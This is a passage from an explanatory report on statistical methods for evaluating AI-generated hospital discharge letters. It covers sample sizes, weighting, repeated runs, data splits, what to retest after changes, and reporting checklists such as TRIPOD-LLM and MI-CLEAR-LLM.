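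Kim reports smaller gains from adjusting the sampling rate to the judge's reliability on each type of output. This reduced the number of expert ratings needed by up to 12.9% when reliability varied greatly between types, and by about 2% when it varied moderately. In one of Kim's examples, the best split of ratings across types requires 94 ratings, while a valid but poorly designed split requires 195. By the same formula, sampling every type at the same rate would require about 101.

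Weighting can't correct for some sampling methods. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes reading only the items on which a model is least confident. This may find many errors, but the confident items have no chance of being selected, so weighting can't make up for their absence. Another method in the same paper samples items in proportion to their predicted error and mixes in 10% uniform sampling, which gives every item some chance of being selected.

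The team in the discharge-letter example can also include the targeted lists in its overall estimate. It read all 80 of them, so each represents only itself, while the randomly chosen lists represent the other 920. This works only if the team records how it selected each list.

### How many labels and how many runs

The number of expert labels should depend on how precise an estimate the decision needs. To estimate an acceptance rate near 95% to within 2 percentage points, the hospital would need about 460 labels. Automatic scores for 1,000 letters would reduce this to about 430 if *R*² is 0.10, or about 200 if *R*² is 0.70, according to Kim's formula. However many letters it scores automatically, the hospital would still need at least (1 − *R*²) times the original number of labels.

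Planners have to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will be too small. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides the R package pppower for these calculations. According to the paper, planners who treat predicted labels as real ones will overestimate a study's power, its chance of detecting a true difference.

Measuring rare serious errors usually requires larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that such errors affect fewer than 1% of letters, clinicians would have to read about 300 random letters and find none. If they found one letter with an error, they would have to read about 470 in total without finding another.

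A model may also give different outputs for the same notes. An error rate of 5% could mean that the same 5% of letters always fail, or that every letter has a 5% chance of failing on each run. Over five runs, 5% of letters would fail at least once in the first case and about 23% in the second. The first pattern suggests a problem with particular kinds of patient, while the second means that a letter that passes on one run may fail on another.

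Repeated runs show which pattern is present, but five runs on each of 100 patients are much weaker evidence than one run on each of 500. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of extra runs among inputs that have been run only a few times, to find failures that the first runs missed. In the discharge-letter example, the team could rerun the letters that include high-risk drugs.

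### Separating the data and repeating the evaluation

The team should set thresholds, normalisation rules and judge prompts on different patients from those in the final test. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, split their data by date. They trained a classifier to predict which responses users would reject from a language model built into a hospital's record system. They trained the first version on eight weeks of feedback, chose its settings and thresholds on the next four, and tested it on the following 19. They retrained it weekly as new feedback arrived, but kept the settings fixed. Testing on later data is closer to real use than testing on a random split, because the test period includes any changes in how people use the system.

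The study also shows why user feedback can't replace a random sample. Users rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Nurses gave feedback much more readily than resident doctors, who used the system often but rarely rated it.

Expert labels used to train a judge belong with the development data. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that 93 physician-scored responses were enough to improve a small judge on a diagnostic task. All 93 came from two cases, so a fair test of the judge needs responses to other cases.

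After a change, the team has to repeat some of the work, depending on what changed.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The judge, embedding model or normalisation rules | Rescore the stored outputs and compare them with the existing expert labels |
| The evaluated model or its prompt | Generate new outputs and label a new random sample |
| The patients, ward or letter template | Audit the references and label a new random sample |
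| Nothing, as far as the team knows | Rerun a fixed set of inputs at regular intervals and compare the outputs |

The first row takes the least work because, as Fiedler points out, a new judge can score the same labelled outputs without new human labels. But if the team tries 20 judges this way and keeps the best, that judge's agreement with the experts will be partly luck, and the team will need new labels to estimate it fairly. The last row is for commercial models that the vendor may update without notice. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version where possible.

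If the hospital in the example fixes the error involving drugs changed on the day of discharge, the second row applies. The hospital should test the new version on new patients, because the developers have already seen the failures in the first 1,000 letters.

### What to report

Two guidelines cover most of what readers need to know about the model and the study. One, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), lists 19 main items and 50 subitems, covering a paper from title to discussion. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every type of study. For expert annotation, the items include the instructions given to annotators, their number and background, and how well they agreed.

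Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, present an updated version of a shorter checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, for studies of accuracy. It covers:

- the model's name, version and dates of use
- how the researchers handled variation between runs
- the full wording of the prompts
- how they entered the prompts, for example whether each case started a new session
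- how they tested and improved the prompts
- whether the test data were independent of the data used to develop the model or prompts

Many studies leave out such details. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 246 radiology studies from late 2022 to 2024 against items from MI-CLEAR-LLM and other sources, and judged the reporting insufficient.

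For commercial models that change over time, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends reporting the vendor's version string, the exact dates of use and any changes the vendor announced during the study. It also suggests keeping the inputs and outputs, so that the findings still make sense after the vendor withdraws the model.

When an evaluation combines several methods, its report needs more detail. Fiedler's checklist covers whether each rate is raw or corrected, which correction the researchers used, whether the compared models shared the same expert labels, and which sources of random variation the intervals account for. It also includes the scorer's sensitivity, specificity and *J*, with intervals. The discharge-letter report should add the version of every scorer, how the team selected the letters that clinicians read, and the numbers of true and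 false positives and negatives in each comparison with the experts. Those numbers would show that the specificity of 0.60 comes from only five lists.
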